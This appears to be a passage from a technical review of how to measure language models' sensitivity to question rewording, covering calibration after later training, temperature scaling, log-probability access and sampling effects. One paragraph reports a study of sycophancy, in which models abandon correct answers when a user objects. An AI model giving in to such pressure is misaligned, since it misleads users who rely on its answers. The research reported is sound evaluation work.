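Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are marked. This is convincing for overall accuracy, but less so for single questions. When people marked the written answers, 27% of the questions still switched between right and wrong at least once across the 12 wordings. This fits the instability that Faghih and colleagues found even when overall accuracy was steady.

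### What later training does to calibration

A base language model has only learned to continue text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions and often train it further to reason before it answers. Müller and colleagues compared models from five providers at these stages, using the probability of the first answer token on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) in most model families. Many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter whatever the question, though Mistral's models were an exception.

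Reasoning models differed by provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral concentrated their probability in the same way. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, which compare several options as they reason, spread theirs out and were about as well calibrated as base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that the training methods explain the difference, but the providers don't publish enough detail to test this.

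The effects of architecture and training recipe were hard to separate in image classifiers. A tuned language model, however, usually has the same architecture as its base model, so the change in calibration must come from the later training. Two models with the same architecture can therefore have probabilities on very different scales, which makes the case against comparing raw probabilities stronger than it was for ImageNet-P.

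Later training can also improve calibration. Finlay and colleagues added a reward for accurate stated confidence to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The reward is $1 - (p - t)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $t$ is a target. For confidence stated before reasoning, the target is the share of attempts that succeed. For confidence stated afterwards, it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a set of mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters reached an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method that asks for confidence only once. In the instruction-tuned models that Müller and colleagues tested, which lacked such training, stated confidence showed no correlation with accuracy.

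### Whether a temperature can repair the damage

Müller and colleagues argue that rescaling can't correct probabilities that have collapsed onto one letter. Temperature scaling needs the confidences to retain some relation to correctness, and they think that relation is gone.

Confidences that are all close to 1 can still contain information about which answers are more likely to be correct. Suppose a model answers two questions with two options each, with confidences of 0.9999 and 0.999999. Rescaling with a temperature of 8 turns these into 0.76 and 0.85. If the model is right more often on the second kind of question, the small difference between the original confidences was informative. Rescaling fails only if such differences no longer track correctness or if rounding has erased them.

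Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, report results that suggest a different weakness. They took four models that had become badly calibrated after training on human preferences and tested them on multiple-choice exam questions. They fitted each temperature once on Alpaca, a general collection of questions and answers, and once on questions like those in the test. These are the ECEs:

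| Model | As trained | Temperature from other data | Temperature from matching data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Fitting a single temperature for each model on data that matched the test questions removed more than 80% of the calibration error for Llama and Mistral and about half for Vicuna and OLMo, so preference training had not destroyed the information in these models' probabilities. Fitting the temperature on other data made two of the four models worse. Llama moved from third place to first when its temperature was fitted on matching data, though the lowest errors are close enough that noise could change their order.

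ImageNet's clean photographs were the obvious data for fitting a temperature. General-purpose language models have no such standard data, so organisers would need to fit a new temperature for every model on every collection of questions. Fitting it on the original wordings might still work for a rewording test, because a reworded exam question is much closer to the original than Alpaca is. Jin and colleagues didn't test whether a temperature fitted this way would still suit the new wordings.

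### What outsiders can see

There is also a practical reason to score answers rather than probabilities. According to *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), OpenAI-style interfaces return log-probabilities for only the most likely next tokens, usually up to 20. That is enough for a multiple-choice question if all four letters are among them. Müller and colleagues had to leave a base version of Google's Gemma 3 out of one experiment because the letters weren't in its top 20.

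The limit is a bigger problem for a score like Mishra and colleagues', which needs the probability of a particular answer. If an irrelevant number makes the right answer thousands of times less likely, that answer may drop off the list, and the score would be missing in the cases where the effect is largest. Organisers also can't rescale a shortened list exactly, because the new total depends on the tokens the list leaves out.

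Probability-based tests therefore tend to use models with public weights. Mishra and colleagues and Liu and Chu used such models, as did *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which covers 50. Hua and colleagues used log-likelihoods only for their four open models, but could also judge written answers from three commercial ones. *RoParQ* (2025), which scores how much accuracy varies across paraphrases, includes the commercial models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

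### When temperature changes the answer

Temperature never changes an image classifier's decision, but this part of the original argument doesn't carry over completely to language models. If a model draws its tokens at random, temperature affects its answers. Temperature has no effect on the text if the model always takes the most probable token, which is how Faghih and colleagues generated their answers.

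If a model chooses between two answers and gives one a probability of 0.9, two answers sampled for the identical question will differ 18% of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.988, and the sampled answers then differ only 2.4% of the time. Counting how often sampled answers change after a question is reworded would therefore make the more confident model look more robust, even if rewording had no effect on either model.

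Testers can measure how often a model changes its answer without pushback and allow for it. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) study whether models abandon an answer when a user objects, and compare each replay with a control that leaves out the objection. Across 11 models, the objection had an effect several times larger near the point where a model is undecided, much as images near a class boundary produce most flips. They also warn that a single flip rate does not distinguish a model that corrects a mistake from one that gives in to pressure.

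Temperature can change which whole answer is most probable. Suppose one answer is a single token with a probability of 0.4, and another has two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 each, for a total probability of 0.36. At a temperature of 0.5, if each step offers only two tokens, the single-token answer's probability falls to 0.31 and the two-token answer's rises to 0.48. Benchmarks that pick the most probable of several longer options therefore lack the protection that ImageNet-P gets from scoring decisions rather than probabilities.

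Random sampling also weakens the case against using probabilities. A language model that gives the same answer in 70% of samples will give it to about 70% of the users who ask, whereas an image classifier's confidence of 0.7 needn't correspond to anything it does. If rewording the question lowers the share of samples with that answer from 90% to 60%, users see the difference whether or not the model is calibrated. The share depends on the sampling temperature, so a fair test should use the temperature that users get.

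Agreement among samples was also the only one of four methods to give well-calibrated confidence in the long-answer tests of Müller and colleagues. It requires only the model's answers, but it requires ten per question instead of one, and a model that repeats the same mistake will still look confident. Ten samples are too few to judge a single question, since a fall from nine matching answers to six has a standard error of about 1.8 answers. The average over 500 questions with falls of that size would have a standard error of less than one percentage point.
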